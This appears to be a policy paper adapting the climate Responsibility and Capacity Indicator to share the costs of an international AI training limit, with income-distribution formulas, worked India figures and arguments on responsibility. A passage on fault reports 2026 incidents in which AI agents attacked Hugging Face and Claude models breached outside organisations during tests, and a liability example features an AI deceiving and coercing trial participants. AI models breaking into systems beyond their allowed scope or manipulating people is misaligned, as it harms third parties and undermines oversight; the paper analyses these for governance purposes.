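The case for a freedom to train models draws on the Declaration's words about participating and contributing. *AI and the Global South* (Danish, 2026), a paper for the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, warns that these countries could become passive recipients of AI who supply data and cheap labour while the profits go elsewhere. It cites a suggestion that governments will allocate around $1.3 trillion by 2030 to domestic data centres, locally trained models and other parts of "sovereign AI". Developing countries have a serious economic interest in training their own models, but a ceiling on training would still leave room for smaller local ones. A right to exceed the ceiling would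 allow countries to create the danger that the agreement is meant to prevent, and no one's basic well-being depends on having that right.

The stronger complaint is that a ceiling preserves an unequal starting point. Companies that trained large models before the ceiling took effect could keep selling them, while countries without such models could no longer build their own. That is a reason to share access to existing models.

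Access to AI services fits both the word "enjoy" and the individual right in the climate framework. Effoduh and colleagues argue, based on the 1966 covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, that closing the AI divide is a legal duty of international cooperation rather than charity. A health worker who can consult a good diagnostic model gains something close to the basic well-being the threshold protects.

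Danish reports 2025 data from the International Telecommunication Union showing that 94 percent of people in high-income countries use the internet, compared with 23 percent in low-income countries. These figures do not measure AI use, but at most 23 percent of people in low-income countries can use online AI services directly. Roughly 600 million Africans also had no electricity in 2022. Removing every limit on AI training would therefore not bring AI to most people in the poorest countries.

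The right might instead protect income that a limit prevents people from earning. Effoduh and colleagues cite a forecast that AI would add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, of which only about $1.7 trillion would go to developing countries other than China. The forecast covers AI in general, so it is weak evidence about the models that a limit would ban. Still, it suggests that a fund for lost income would pay most of its money to richer countries and China unless it was reserved for people below the threshold. A limit would also prevent some losses, because AI can destroy jobs without making economies more productive, as Danish points out. Access is a better basis for the right, since an inspector can check whether a clinic has a working service but not what the clinic would have earned without the limit.

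### Three designs

The simplest design keeps only the income threshold. It uses existing statistics and protects poor people from the bill wherever they live. But it gives them no share in the benefits of AI, and a government could lower its bill by choosing statistics that make its people look poorer. Even honest changes of method can move millions of people across a poverty line. The World Bank cut by 180 million its estimate of how many people were below the lower-middle-income line in 2022, mostly because of a new Indian survey. Older surveys asked what people had consumed in the past 30 days, whereas the new one asks about the past week for perishable food and the past year for some other items. An AI agreement would therefore need an outside body to set the method for every country.

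A second design would use the shared bill to fund an AI-access floor, a guaranteed minimum of AI services for people below the threshold. This would give poorer states a reason to join beyond a low bill. The floor would have to be narrow, because the International Telecommunication Union estimates that closing the digital divide by 2030 would take $2.6 to 2.8 trillion, at least 130 times the illustrative annual bill. A $20 billion fund could reasonably pay for services in clinics, schools and farm advice centres that are already online, but it could not connect everyone else.

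Suppliers and recipients could both abuse the floor. AI companies in the leading country could sell the fund overpriced subscriptions and so recover their country's contribution as revenue, and their government could threaten to cut off a recipient in a dispute. A recipient government could request chips for hospitals and use them for forbidden training. Inspectors could limit the training risk by supervising large clusters, and competitive tenders would keep prices down. Recipients' dependence on suppliers would be harder to prevent. Effoduh and colleagues propose testing AI arrangements by who benefits, who bears the cost, who has a voice in setting standards and whether poorer countries build capacity of their own. Free subscriptions would help with the first two tests but not the last two. Local staff and a choice of suppliers would make the floor more useful but also more expensive.

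Under a national exemption, every country below some average income would owe nothing. The Declaration gives this some support, since it grants the right to peoples as well as to individuals. The exemption would also save work, because the least developed countries in the example above would together owe only about $20 million, which might not be worth collecting.

An exemption based on average income can overlook a large country's total capacity. China's average income in the 2010 projection was $5,899, so exempting countries that averaged under $7,500 would have excused it completely, even though it had 5.8 percent of the world's capacity. Such an exemption would also excuse wealthy people in poor countries. Limiting it to the least developed countries would reduce both problems, provided that it excused those countries only from payment. If exempt states could also ignore the ceiling on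 training, an AI company could build its next data centre in one of them, and the host government could charge the company for doing so.

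## Measuring capacity by income or by AI resources

The climate index measures what a country can pay by adding up its people's income above the development threshold. Income is the usual basis in climate finance, and the World Resources Institute's *Technical Note* on its Climate Finance Calculator also uses it to measure ability to pay. An AI agreement could instead measure capacity by a country's AI resources, such as chips, researchers and electricity. Income is the better basis for dividing costs, although it misses some of the wealth that governments hold abroad.

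### From average income to capacity

Few countries publish a full list of who earns what, so the index estimates each country's income distribution from two published numbers, average income and the Gini coefficient. The Gini coefficient runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person has all of it. The index assumes that incomes are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve, so most people have modest incomes and a few have very large ones. According to the documentation of IFs, a global forecasting model at the University of Denver, the lognormal is the most widely used formula for income distributions.

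fair-shares' *Adjustment Functions*, the manual of an independent software package, gives the full calculation. In the version below, *m* is average income, *G* the Gini coefficient, *T* the threshold and *N* the population. Φ(*x*) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it.

1. The spread of incomes is σ = √2 × Φ⁻¹((1 + *G*)/2).
2. The threshold's position on the bell curve is *z* = ln(*T*/*m*)/σ + σ/2.
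3. The share of people above the threshold is 1 − Φ(*z*).
4. Those people's share of national income is 1 − Φ(*z* − σ).
5. Capacity is *N* × [*m*(1 − Φ(*z* − σ)) − *T*(1 − Φ(*z*))].

The last step takes all the income of people above the threshold and subtracts the part that the threshold exempts for each of them.

The index's developers use the same method. *Calculations for the Climate Equity Reference Calculator (CERc)* (Kemp-Benedict, Athanasiou and colleagues, 2018) documents the current online tool. The source code of an earlier version, *gdrs.c* (EcoEquity and Stockholm Environment Institute), derives the spread from the Gini coefficient and then computes capacity with the formula in step 5. For average income, it uses gross domestic product (GDP) per person, adjusted for purchasing power.

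In this formula, inequality raises capacity most in poor countries. With a threshold of $7,500 and an average income of $3,000, fair-shares finds that capacity is 1.6 percent of GDP when the Gini is 0.30 and 21.5 percent when it is 0.60. With an average income of $20,000, the same increase in the Gini raises capacity only from 63 to 70 percent. Baer and colleagues illustrate the effect of inequality with two imaginary countries, Fairland and Unfairland, which have the same average income but different capacities.

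### India worked through

Baer and colleagues projected that in 2010 India would have an average income of $2,818, nearly 6 percent of its people above the threshold, and 0.66 percent of the world's capacity. A Gini coefficient of 0.45 reproduces these results, as the first column of figures below shows. India's capacity comes to $263 billion, or 0.66 percent of the $40 trillion they calculated for the world.

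The second column is a new calculation for roughly the present day. It uses the updated threshold of $10,400 in 2021 international dollars and keeps the Gini at 0.45. The average income of $10,000 and the population of 1.45 billion are round working figures, not official statistics.

| | 2010 projection | Present-day illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Average income, *m* | $2,818 | $10,000 |
| Threshold, *T* | $7,500 | $10,400 |
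| Spread, σ | 0.845 | 0.845 |
| Position of threshold, *z* | 1.581 | 0.469 |
| People above threshold | 5.7% | 32.0% |
| Their share of income | 23.1% | 64.7% |
| Capacity per person | $224 | $3,144 |
| Population, *N* | 1.18 billion | 1.45 billion |
| National capacity | $263 billion | $4.56 trillion |

In the present-day column, about 460 million people receive $9.38 trillion of India's $14.5 trillion income. The threshold exempts $4.82 trillion of their income, which leaves $4.56 trillion.

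Adjusted for US inflation, average income in the second column is about 2.6 times as high as in the first, but capacity is about 12 times as high. Capacity grew faster than income because many Indians had incomes not far below the threshold. Some of the increase may come from newer price surveys rather than economic growth.

If capacity were the amount by which a country's average income exceeds the threshold, India would have none, because its average of $10,000 is below the $10,400 threshold, even though 460 million Indians have incomes above it. If the average rose to $11,000, India's capacity would go from zero to $870 billion by this method, and from $4.6 trillion to $5.5 trillion by the full formula. Baer and colleagues rejected the national average because it ignores what they call the "North within the South".

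A weakness of the full formula is that its result depends heavily on the Gini. India's official surveys measure household consumption, which is usually more equal than income because rich people save more of their income. A negotiator who wanted a small obligation for India would therefore choose the consumption Gini. This table keeps the other present-day inputs the same.

| Gini | People above threshold | National capacity |
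|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 35% | $3.4 trillion |
| 0.45 | 32% | $4.6 trillion |
| 0.60 | 26% | $6.3 trillion |

The 32 percent is probably too high because, according to the IFs documentation, poverty rates calculated from national accounts such as GDP tend to be lower than those from surveys. An AI agreement should use the same kind of Gini and the same kind of average for every country.

Measured capacity also depends on the exchange rate. The 2008 edition adds up capacity in international dollars, but the code by EcoEquity and the Stockholm Environment Institute applies the threshold in international dollars and then converts the total at market exchange rates. If one US dollar bought as much in India as four did in the United States, India's capacity would fall from $4.56 trillion to $1.14 trillion after conversion. The conversion suits AI limits well because an inspection agency would buy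 much of its equipment at world prices, whereas international dollars measure whether someone in India can afford food and rent.

### What an AI measure would count

Income says nothing about whether a country could build or control frontier AI. A rival measure would cover the things needed to do that, and Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, offer a starting list. They divide a country's capacity for AI governance into five parts:

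- technological infrastructure, including chips, data centres and electricity
- research and innovation
- capital and industry
- human capital and skills
- institutions and regulation

Their framework groups developing countries by capability and policy aims rather than giving each a single score. It places India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in a "sovereignty-shaping" group and most African Union members in a "development-first" group.

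A measure of capacity for AI limits would have to include control of the chip supply chain. Cai and Guan note that making advanced AI chips depends on a handful of producers, such as Taiwan's TSMC. A government with authority over such a producer could slow frontier AI everywhere, even if its own country trained no frontier models. The measure should also include the ability to inspect, because a state cannot enforce a ceiling on training runs if its officials cannot tell what a data centre is doing. Cai and Guan think developing countries are truly included in AI governance only when they can evaluate models themselves.

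The International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes the best-known index of this kind. Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* (2026) describes it as a score from 0 to 1 that combines digital infrastructure, human capital and labour market policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. The average is 0.68 for advanced economies, 0.46 for emerging markets and 0.32 for low-income countries.

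The IMF designed the score to show how ready countries are for AI, and it would work badly as a basis for payment. The average score for advanced economies is only about twice that for low-income countries, while in Baer and colleagues' 2010 projection, average income in high-income countries is about 23 times that in low-income ones. The score also doesn't account for a country's size, so it has to be multiplied by a measure of size, such as population, before it can be used to divide a bill. The calculation below matches the IMF's groups to the World Bank groups that Baer and colleagues used, although the two classifications are not identical. Multiplying the three average scores by population gives the following rough shares.

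| Country group | Share by readiness score × population | Share by income above threshold |
|---|---|---|
| High-income | 23% | 77% |
| Middle-income | 63% | 23% |
| Low-income | 15% | 0.2% |

If capacity were measured by AI resources instead of income, low-income countries would pay about 70 times as much. A government that improved its schools or hired competent regulators would also raise its capacity score and therefore have to pay more.

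Counts of physical resources have different faults. Cai and Guan give two figures for the number of data centres in the United States, over 5,400 from Stanford University's AI Index and over 4,438 from a commercial directory. The directory lists about 500 each for Germany and Britain and 369 for China, which would rank China below both in computing capacity. A warehouse of office servers counts the same as a hall full of AI chips. Electrical power is a better guide to size. Brookings reports that about 75 percent of the 23 gigawatts of data-centre capacity under construction in September 2025 was in the United States, but that figure includes centres that have little to do with AI.

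### Ability to pay and ability to act

Even an accurate count of every chip would give little information about which countries can afford to pay into the common fund. According to Brookings, India's government pays for access to a public pool of about 18,000 graphics processors. If each cost as much as Nvidia's H100 did in 2025, the pool would be worth about $560 million, or roughly 0.05 percent of India's capacity at market exchange rates. Inspectors can use information about the pool to decide where to look, but India could contribute to the fund even if it owned none of those processors.

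Investment is closer to ability to pay, but it can also mislead. Cai and Guan give private AI investment in 2025 as $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. If the two countries split a bill in proportion to private investment, China would pay 4 percent, compared with 16 percent under the income measure using the 2010 projection. The investment figure leaves out Chinese state spending, and it shows how much investors chose to put into AI rather than how much a country could pay.

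Electricity raises a similar problem. Brazil gets 88 percent of its power from renewable sources, which Brookings sees as an advantage in attracting AI data centres. That is a reason to expect data centres there later, but it gives the Brazilian treasury no money now. AI limits might prevent Brazil from using the advantage, and it would be odd to charge a country for an opportunity the agreement takes away.

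A reasonable argument for counting AI resources is that the countries with the most chips and engineers can do the most to make limits work, and an agreement that required only money might leave their abilities unused. Negotiators can address this by assigning tasks separately from costs. The country that controls chip manufacturing could track exports, and countries with expert evaluators could train inspectors. The fund could pay them for that work or deduct its value from what they owe.

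The division also helps states that can neither pay nor act. A poor country without inspectors would have a low bill because of its income, and its lack of inspectors would be a reason to send it help. Cai and Guan propose multilateral finance for building this kind of capacity. If capacity were measured by AI resources instead, training inspectors would raise the country's bill.

### Counting the same chips twice

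The RCI normally gives responsibility and capacity a weight of 0.5 each, although Baer and colleagues' formula allows other weights. If responsibility for AI risk depends on the frontier compute a country has used, and capacity also depends on compute, the same chips increase both terms.

The table compares the two versions using illustrative shares. It assumes that each country's share of present compute equals its share of past frontier compute.

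| | Leading AI country | Rich state without chips | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above threshold | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Frontier compute | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| RCI with capacity as income | 52.5% | 5% | 42.5% |
| RCI with capacity as compute | 75% | 0% | 25% |

When responsibility and capacity both measure compute, the RCI is just a country's share of compute, so a rich state without chips bears none of the burden. Mixing income and compute within the capacity term reduces this problem but does not remove it. If compute makes up half of capacity, it determines 75 percent of the index, even though the published weights still appear to give responsibility and capacity equal importance.

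An advocate of the compute measure could reply that the climate index has this overlap too. Rich countries generally emit more, and Baer and colleagues even use income to divide a country's emissions among its people. But a country's shares of world income and emissions can differ widely. In the 2010 projection, France had 4.1 percent of the world's capacity and 2.4 percent of its responsibility, while Russia had 2.7 and 4.9 percent. Present and past compute can also differ, because a country might buy its first chips this year or use its chips only to run existing models. The overlap between them would still be large, since developers keep using the chips on which they trained earlier models.

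Negotiators who want the leading AI country to pay more than the income version requires can raise the weight on responsibility. In this example, raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 increases the leader's share to 61.5 percent, while the rich state still pays 3 percent. Everyone can then see what the negotiators have decided.

### Rich people in poor countries

Baer and colleagues applied the threshold to individuals so that wealthy people could not "hide behind the poor" in their own countries. Their example was Mukesh Ambani, then the world's 14th richest man, who was building a 60-storey house in Mumbai at an estimated cost of half a billion dollars. They thought it absurd for an index to ignore his wealth.

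The example now applies directly to AI, because Ambani's group, Reliance Industries, is one of the Indian conglomerates building AI data centres. Such projects can harm the poor without benefiting them. According to Brookings, data centres are among India's fastest-growing industrial users of water. If India were exempt because of its average income, the owners of these conglomerates would be exempt too.

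A charge based on data centres would fall on their owners only indirectly. An Indian conglomerate might build a centre and rent all of it to an American company, and the agreement would need a rule on whose compute it was. Measuring capacity by income largely avoids this problem, because the rent goes to the Indian owner and the profit from the AI service goes to the American company.

The lognormal formula does not describe the very rich well. With the present-day inputs above, it predicts that only about three people in India have incomes over $1 million a year in international dollars, far fewer than the real number. This error has little effect on basic capacity, which counts every dollar above the threshold equally. The total stays the same if the formula assigns some of a billionaire's income to less wealthy people who are already above the threshold.

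Undercounting the highest incomes matters more if the index charges the rich at a higher rate. Greenhouse Development Rights describes a 2014 tool from two campaign groups that adds a "luxury threshold" of $50,000. In the code by EcoEquity and Stockholm Environment Institute, with a setting of this kind, the share of each extra dollar that counts rises from zero at the lower threshold to 100% at the upper one. With thresholds of $7,500 and $50,000, an American with $10,000 would add about $74 to national capacity, compared with $2,500 without the luxury threshold, and one with $50,000 would add $21,250 instead of $42,500. Income above $50,000 counts in full. A formula that yields almost no millionaires would therefore understate what India's elite can pay, and would have to be corrected with tax records for the highest incomes.

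### Sovereign wealth

In the Gulf, much of the money for AI belongs to the state. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund has allocated more than $40 billion to AI, covering models, software, chips, data centres and energy, according to Brookings. A household survey would miss this money, because the fund does not pay it to families as income.

The index captures some of a government's resources because it uses GDP, which includes the value of the oil a country produces whether the money goes to households or to the state. But GDP leaves out the savings a government has already built up and the returns it earns on investments abroad. If a government fund holds $500 billion in foreign assets and earns 5 percent a year, its $25 billion income is not counted in the home country's GDP, although the government could use it to pay for inspections or buy chips.

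Replacing GDP with gross national income would fix part of this. National income adds what residents and their government earn abroad and subtracts what foreigners earn in the country. The Gulf state's total would then include the fund's foreign returns, and India's would exclude the profits of a foreign-owned data centre. The $500 billion itself would still not count. That seems fair, since the index does not count the savings of rich households either, and the government may be keeping the money for when the oil runs out. An agreement that did count accumulated wealth would have to apply the same rule to private fortunes everywhere.

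### States that cannot tax their rich

The index does not determine whom a government taxes, and many governments could not tax their elites even if they wanted to. Rich people hide income, move it abroad or win exemptions from politicians, so a weak state might tax the poor instead. Baer and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not directly challenge state sovereignty, even though its focus on rich and poor people fits an approach based on class rather than nation.

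The objection is less serious for AI than for climate because the amounts are smaller. If India owed 5 percent of the illustrative $20 billion bill, it would pay $1 billion a year. That is less than 0.1 percent of its capacity at market exchange rates, so the government could fail to tax most of its elite's income and still collect enough from the rest. Lowering a country's bill because it fails to tax the rich would also reward that failure and give the elite another reason to oppose reform.

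Large data centres are easier to tax than hidden income because a company cannot conceal one for long, particularly from inspectors enforcing a limit on training. A centre with 100,000 H100s would hold about $3.1 billion in chips, and a 1 percent annual levy on them would raise $31 million. India would need more than 30 such centres to cover $1 billion, so the levy could supplement an income tax but not replace it. India's total bill would still depend on income, so the chips would not be counted twice.

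Governments could also phase in the payments. Baer and colleagues recommended a short trust-building period in which developing countries would act voluntarily while rich countries showed that they would keep their promises. In an AI agreement, middle-income states could use such a period to set up the levy and improve their tax offices. The objection is strongest for the poorest states, and accepting it for them would cost little, because low-income countries would owe only about $40 million of a $20 billion bill if shares were based on capacity alone.

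## What responsibility for AI risk could mean

Responsibility is the other half of the Responsibility and Capacity Indicator, and it is harder to adapt to AI than capacity. The climate index measures it by cumulative emissions, and Baer and colleagues give two reasons for holding countries responsible for them. Emitters have exhausted the natural "sinks" that absorb greenhouse gases, which leaves others less room to emit, and the gases cause harm. Frontier AI development takes away little that other countries could have used, and the worst harm people fear from it has not happened. But developers already impose a risk that other countries have to spend money to reduce. That justifies including a responsibility term, although it does not show how to measure one.

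### Whether developers use up anything shared

The argument from sinks treats past emissions as a debt. A country that has taken more than its share of the atmosphere owes something to countries that can no longer take theirs. Blomfield traces this idea through many writers on climate justice. *In Defence of Historical Accountability for Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Neumayer, 2000) is among the works that equate the debt with historical accountability.

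AI developers mostly use chips, electricity and skilled staff. These can be scarce, but developers pay for them and the supply can grow. A training run in one country does not permanently reduce the room for training elsewhere. An agreement to cap total compute would make that room scarce, but the scarcity would come from the agreement rather than from earlier training runs.

The amount of risk the world will tolerate is a better candidate for a sink. Suppose governments agreed to keep the chance of an AI catastrophe below 1 percent per decade, and one country's companies accounted for 0.8 percentage points. Developers elsewhere would have to share the remaining 0.2. Yet that country might free up much of its portion within months by withdrawing or repairing dangerous models, whereas an emitter cannot quickly remove a century of its carbon dioxide from the atmosphere.

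Leading developers do use up time that other countries could spend preparing, because their research makes training more efficient. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues estimate, a model that takes 243 units of computation today will take one unit in five years. Governments would have to keep lowering a ceiling on training runs to keep it equally safe, so a country that started late would face a stricter limit because of other countries' discoveries. It would lose little capability, since the same discoveries would let it do more with each run. But it would have less time to prepare its laws and defences, and nobody can return that time or divide it into national shares.

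### How long the danger lasts

Carbon dioxide stays in the air so long that past emissions keep doing harm. Tank concludes in *Offsetting and Past Emissions* that people have to reach net zero over their whole lifetimes, not just in their present emissions. For a pollutant like this, it makes sense to measure responsibility by cumulative emissions.

An AI model can stop being dangerous much sooner. Its developer may withdraw it from service, and if nobody else has a copy, it can do no more damage. Newer models may also make it obsolete. A model that could break into a lot of software when it was new may be nearly useless for that once defenders have used better models to fix the weaknesses. In either case, the old training run adds almost nothing to today's risk, although it may once have added a lot.

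A model's weights are the numbers that store what it has learned. Once a company publishes them or someone steals them, others can keep copies that the company cannot recall. Training methods can last even longer, because developers build each generation of models on the methods of the previous one. An index that added up training runs as if they were tonnes of greenhouse gas would therefore overcount models that companies kept private and later shut down, and undercount published weights and research. To correct this, inspectors would need a record of what happened to each model after training.

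### Contribution and benefit

Philosophers and lawyers have defended several reasons for making someone pay to deal with a danger, and four of these reasons could apply to AI. The table shows who would pay under each. The entries are judgements based on where companies now operate, not calculated shares.

| Basis | Who would pay most | Who would escape |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the risk | The United States, then China | Countries that supply chips or money but train no frontier models |
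| Benefit received | The United States, chip-making economies such as Taiwan, states that invest in AI companies | Countries whose developers make no profit |
| Fault | States with careless companies or regulators | Careful states with large laboratories |
| Present control | The United States, China, chip-making economies, hosts of large data centres | States whose companies have stopped frontier work |

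Contribution fits the index best. Shue (1999), in *Global environment and international inequality*, starts from the rule that children should clean up their own messes. Someone who makes a mess usually benefits from it. If the mess burdens other people without their consent, he has taken an unfair advantage, and they may demand that he carry an extra burden at least large enough to cancel that advantage. Shue applies this rule to the industrial countries that grew rich while they damaged the atmosphere.

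AI developers and their customers similarly receive most of the benefits of more capable models, while third parties who have no choice bear most of the risk. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, calls this the primary market failure in AI.

Rich countries have answered arguments like Shue's by pointing to the medicines and technologies that industrialisation brought to poor countries. Shue replies that rich countries mostly charged for them. His reply is weaker for AI, because companies give away some chatbots and model weights. Still, a person who uses a free chatbot has not agreed to bear the risk of the next model.

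The principle does not determine how much each contributor owes. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil points out that economists can estimate the damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide fairly transparently, but that the risk from a particular action by an AI laboratory is much less transparent. Frontier compute is the obvious substitute for tonnes of gas, but it is a cruder measure, because two training runs of the same size can pose very different risks if one company tests its model carefully and the other does not.

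A charge based on benefit would reach those who profit from AI without training it. Page's *Climatic Justice and Atmospheric Burdens* partly bases what people owe on the benefits they receive from emissions, alongside their wealth and historical responsibility. Shue also relies on benefit when he answers the complaint that people should not pay for their grandparents' emissions. A child born in Belgium in 1975 could expect better medical care, food and schooling than one born in Bangladesh, largely because of earlier industrial activity.

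The strongest case for applying this basis to AI concerns suppliers and investors. A government fund that owns part of a frontier company shares in its profits even if the fund's country has never trained a large model. But if capacity is based on national income, it already includes most of these profits, so counting them as responsibility too would charge a country twice for the same money. Charging for the use of AI would be worse, because a country would pay more when its hospitals used an existing model to diagnose patients. That would discourage the access that poorer countries need.

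### Fault and control

A company is at fault when it fails to take reasonable care. Shue separates fault from responsibility. He thinks it would be unfair to punish factory owners for damage they could not have foreseen, for example by demanding double or triple damages, but fair to make them pay for the damage itself. Applied to AI, his distinction would make fault a reason to charge a company more than it owes for its contribution.

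Incidents in 2026 provide some evidence about fault. In July, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI concluded in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that the agents were probably its own. It identified them on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Anthropic then announced that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

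Misconfiguring a test is ordinary carelessness, and the companies knew that the abilities they were testing could damage outside systems. However, a developer that ran no such tests would have had no such incidents to report, even if its models were more dangerous. An index that counted each incident against a country would also discourage companies from disclosing incidents.

Existing incident counts would be a poor measure of a country's responsibility for catastrophic AI risk. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) counts about 400 AI risk incidents in 2019 and over 7,900 in 2024, but these totals include privacy and transparency failures as well as security problems.

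A company's carelessness is not automatically its government's fault, but a government is at fault if it had a duty to regulate and failed to do so. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law already imposes this duty through the right to life and the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay measures against irreversible harm. The paper acknowledges that lawyers still debate the principle's exact content.

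The regulatory failures they list include the Trump administration's revocation of an earlier executive order on AI and the California governor's 2024 veto of a bill on frontier models. A tribunal would have to compare decisions like these across all countries to charge for fault, including the rules governments have adopted since. Few governments would accept an annual charge based on its verdicts. Fault would work better as the basis for a surcharge on a state that had broken the agreement.

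Responsibility could be based on control, meaning who can reduce the danger now. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) argues that frontier developers are the "least-cost avoiders", those who can prevent a catastrophe at the lowest cost. It proposes making them strictly liable, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. An essay in Noema similarly compares frontier AI to keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite. The owner of an escaped tiger has to pay for the damage even if the cage was well built.

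During the July attack, Hugging Face could defend its own systems, but OpenAI was in the best position to stop the agents. OpenAI could not do so until it knew that the agents were its own. A duty based on control therefore has to include monitoring as well as the ability to switch a system off.

Control could also create duties for countries with almost no record in frontier AI. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome*, argue that countries such as India and Singapore could affect catastrophic risk. Companies might train dangerous models on supercomputers or in data centres there, local developers might adapt openly published models, and local workers might supply the human feedback used in training. India had already built 18 supercomputers when they wrote. India should know what people run on these machines, but charging it for models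 that nobody has trained would be unfair.

Control, like AI resources, is therefore a better basis for assigning tasks than for dividing costs. If control also determined who pays, a country could end its obligation by closing its laboratories, even if other people kept using the model weights those laboratories had published.

### Risk without harm

Many philosophers think people have a right not to have others subject them to a risk of harm, as Smith (2024) reports in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*. They would reject a developer's objection that it has wronged nobody until something goes wrong. But almost everything people do creates some risk, so if the right had no limits, driving to work would violate the rights of every pedestrian on the route.

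*A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines two ways to avoid this result. The first holds that a risk violates a right only when it exceeds some threshold. The second treats the right as not absolute, so people may impose some risks if they compensate those who bear them.

Frontier AI might exceed a threshold because the possible harm is so large. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war. But they accept that scientists disagree about the probability, so negotiators would struggle to decide which training runs exceeded the threshold.

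Instead of probability, Smith uses normalcy, which is roughly whether the harm would be an abnormal event that needed a special explanation. After the incidents of 2026, an agent breaking into an outside system during a test is harder to call abnormal. A global catastrophe would still be abnormal, so normalcy does not settle the main case either. Compensation suits an index better because countries can pay each year without first agreeing that anyone has crossed a threshold.

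The philosopher John Oberdiek holds that a risk can itself be a harm because it leaves people with fewer safe options. His view fits a global catastrophe well, since people can't move away from it as they could from a quarry. *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm* rejects his view, at least when risk is defined as he defines it, by the evidence a reasonable person would use. On that definition, a sound bridge is risky if a reasonable person would think it unsafe, but people could still cross it safely, so they have lost no safe option.

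The index does not depend on the outcome of this dispute. If a quarry owner blasts near a village, the villagers may have to pay for a protective wall and a siren. They can fairly ask the owner to cover the cost even if no rock ever hits a house, provided the danger is credible enough to justify the precautions. Inspections and safety research are similar expenses, and they make up much of the cost that the index would divide. Shue's rule therefore applies to money that countries spend now, whether or not a catastrophe happens.

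Some lawyers have tried to put a price on the risk itself. In Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the starting point is that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. Weil would have courts award extra damages in "near misses", smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. He illustrates the method with an AI system that runs a drug trial and recruits people by deception and coercion:

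1. The trial harms 100 participants, who each lose $100,000, so ordinary damages come to $10 million.
2. The court finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion.
3. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion.
4. The court divides this sum among the participants, who each receive $20 million on top of their $100,000.

The result depends almost entirely on the probability. At 0.02 percent the extra damages would be $200 million, and at 2 percent they would be $20 billion. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) assumes that insurers could feasibly cover all or most of about $20 billion in damages for a frontier AI company. Weil argues that any policy to reduce AI risk depends on a similar estimate, and that a jury has more evidence than a regulator because it can examine a real failure. He concedes that his method would not work if catastrophes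 came without smaller accidents first.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that such damages would be legally unprecedented and would give developers only a vague signal about what to fix. It prefers a government insurance scheme that charges each developer according to its risk. Accurate premiums, if anyone could calculate them, would be an excellent measure of responsibility, because a country's share of responsibility would simply be its developers' share of all premiums.

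### Companies and states

Companies train most frontier models, but the index would assign obligations to governments. Baer and colleagues noticed a similar mismatch between people and nations, and asked whether someone who moves abroad takes their past responsibility with them and whether citizens are responsible for what their leaders do.

An AI company can have ties to many countries. Suppose an American company trains a model in a Norwegian data centre with money from a Gulf state's investment fund, and sells it in Germany. The model's contribution to AI risk should count towards the United States' responsibility, because the United States can regulate the developer and tax its profits. Norway should inspect the data centre. The fund's returns should count towards the Gulf state's capacity, and Germany should owe nothing extra for using the model. If the company later moves its headquarters,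 its past training runs should still count towards the United States' responsibility. Otherwise, countries could get rid of their responsibility by encouraging developers to leave.

Nuclear law places liability on the operator of a plant instead, even if a supplier or builder contributed to the accident. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* proposes treating AI developers the same way and capping their liability to keep insurance affordable. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) notes that Germany and Austria contested this approach when governments drafted the Paris Convention on nuclear liability. They were concerned that it required operators to bear more than they could and put efficiency ahead of justice. The paper considers it nearly infeasible to choose one responsible party for AI, because so many parties contribute and their contributions are hard to trace.

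A liability cap strengthens the case for holding states responsible for AI risk. The American Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited what nuclear operators could owe, and the public effectively took on the rest of the risk. Weil thinks this is a bad model for AI, because regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe but nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe. A government that capped its developers' liability would be choosing to let them impose a risk they could not pay for, including on people in other countries.

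Companies could not pay for a catastrophe even if their liability were uncapped. The Noema essay gives the hypothetical example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance, so the developer would have no financial reason to care whether the death toll could be even higher. A government has more money and can stop the company before the accident.

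Ordinary liability is hard to apply to governments. Weil notes that many are immune from lawsuits and that officials respond more to political pressure than to damages. Strict liability in one country could also drive developers to another. A treaty could solve the immunity problem, because governments would agree in advance to pay their shares. But a payment by the government does not make a company more careful, so home governments should recover the responsibility part of the payment through a levy on developers.

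### Credit for safety work

A government that pays for AI safety research will want credit for it. Climate ethics has a parallel debate about offsetting, which means paying to remove or prevent as much carbon dioxide elsewhere as one emits. Barry and Cullity, in *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset*, defend their view that some forms of offsetting leave a person imposing no risk at all. Orri Stefansson had objected that the emissions may harm different people from those the offset helps. The objection is weaker for a global AI catastrophe, because it would endanger largely the same people that safety research protects.

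Measurement is a bigger obstacle. In an example from *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks*, a traveller pays for trees that should capture as much carbon dioxide as her share of a flight released, but no one can calculate how much safety research would cancel out one training run. Negotiators should therefore credit what a country spends, not how much risk it claims to have removed.

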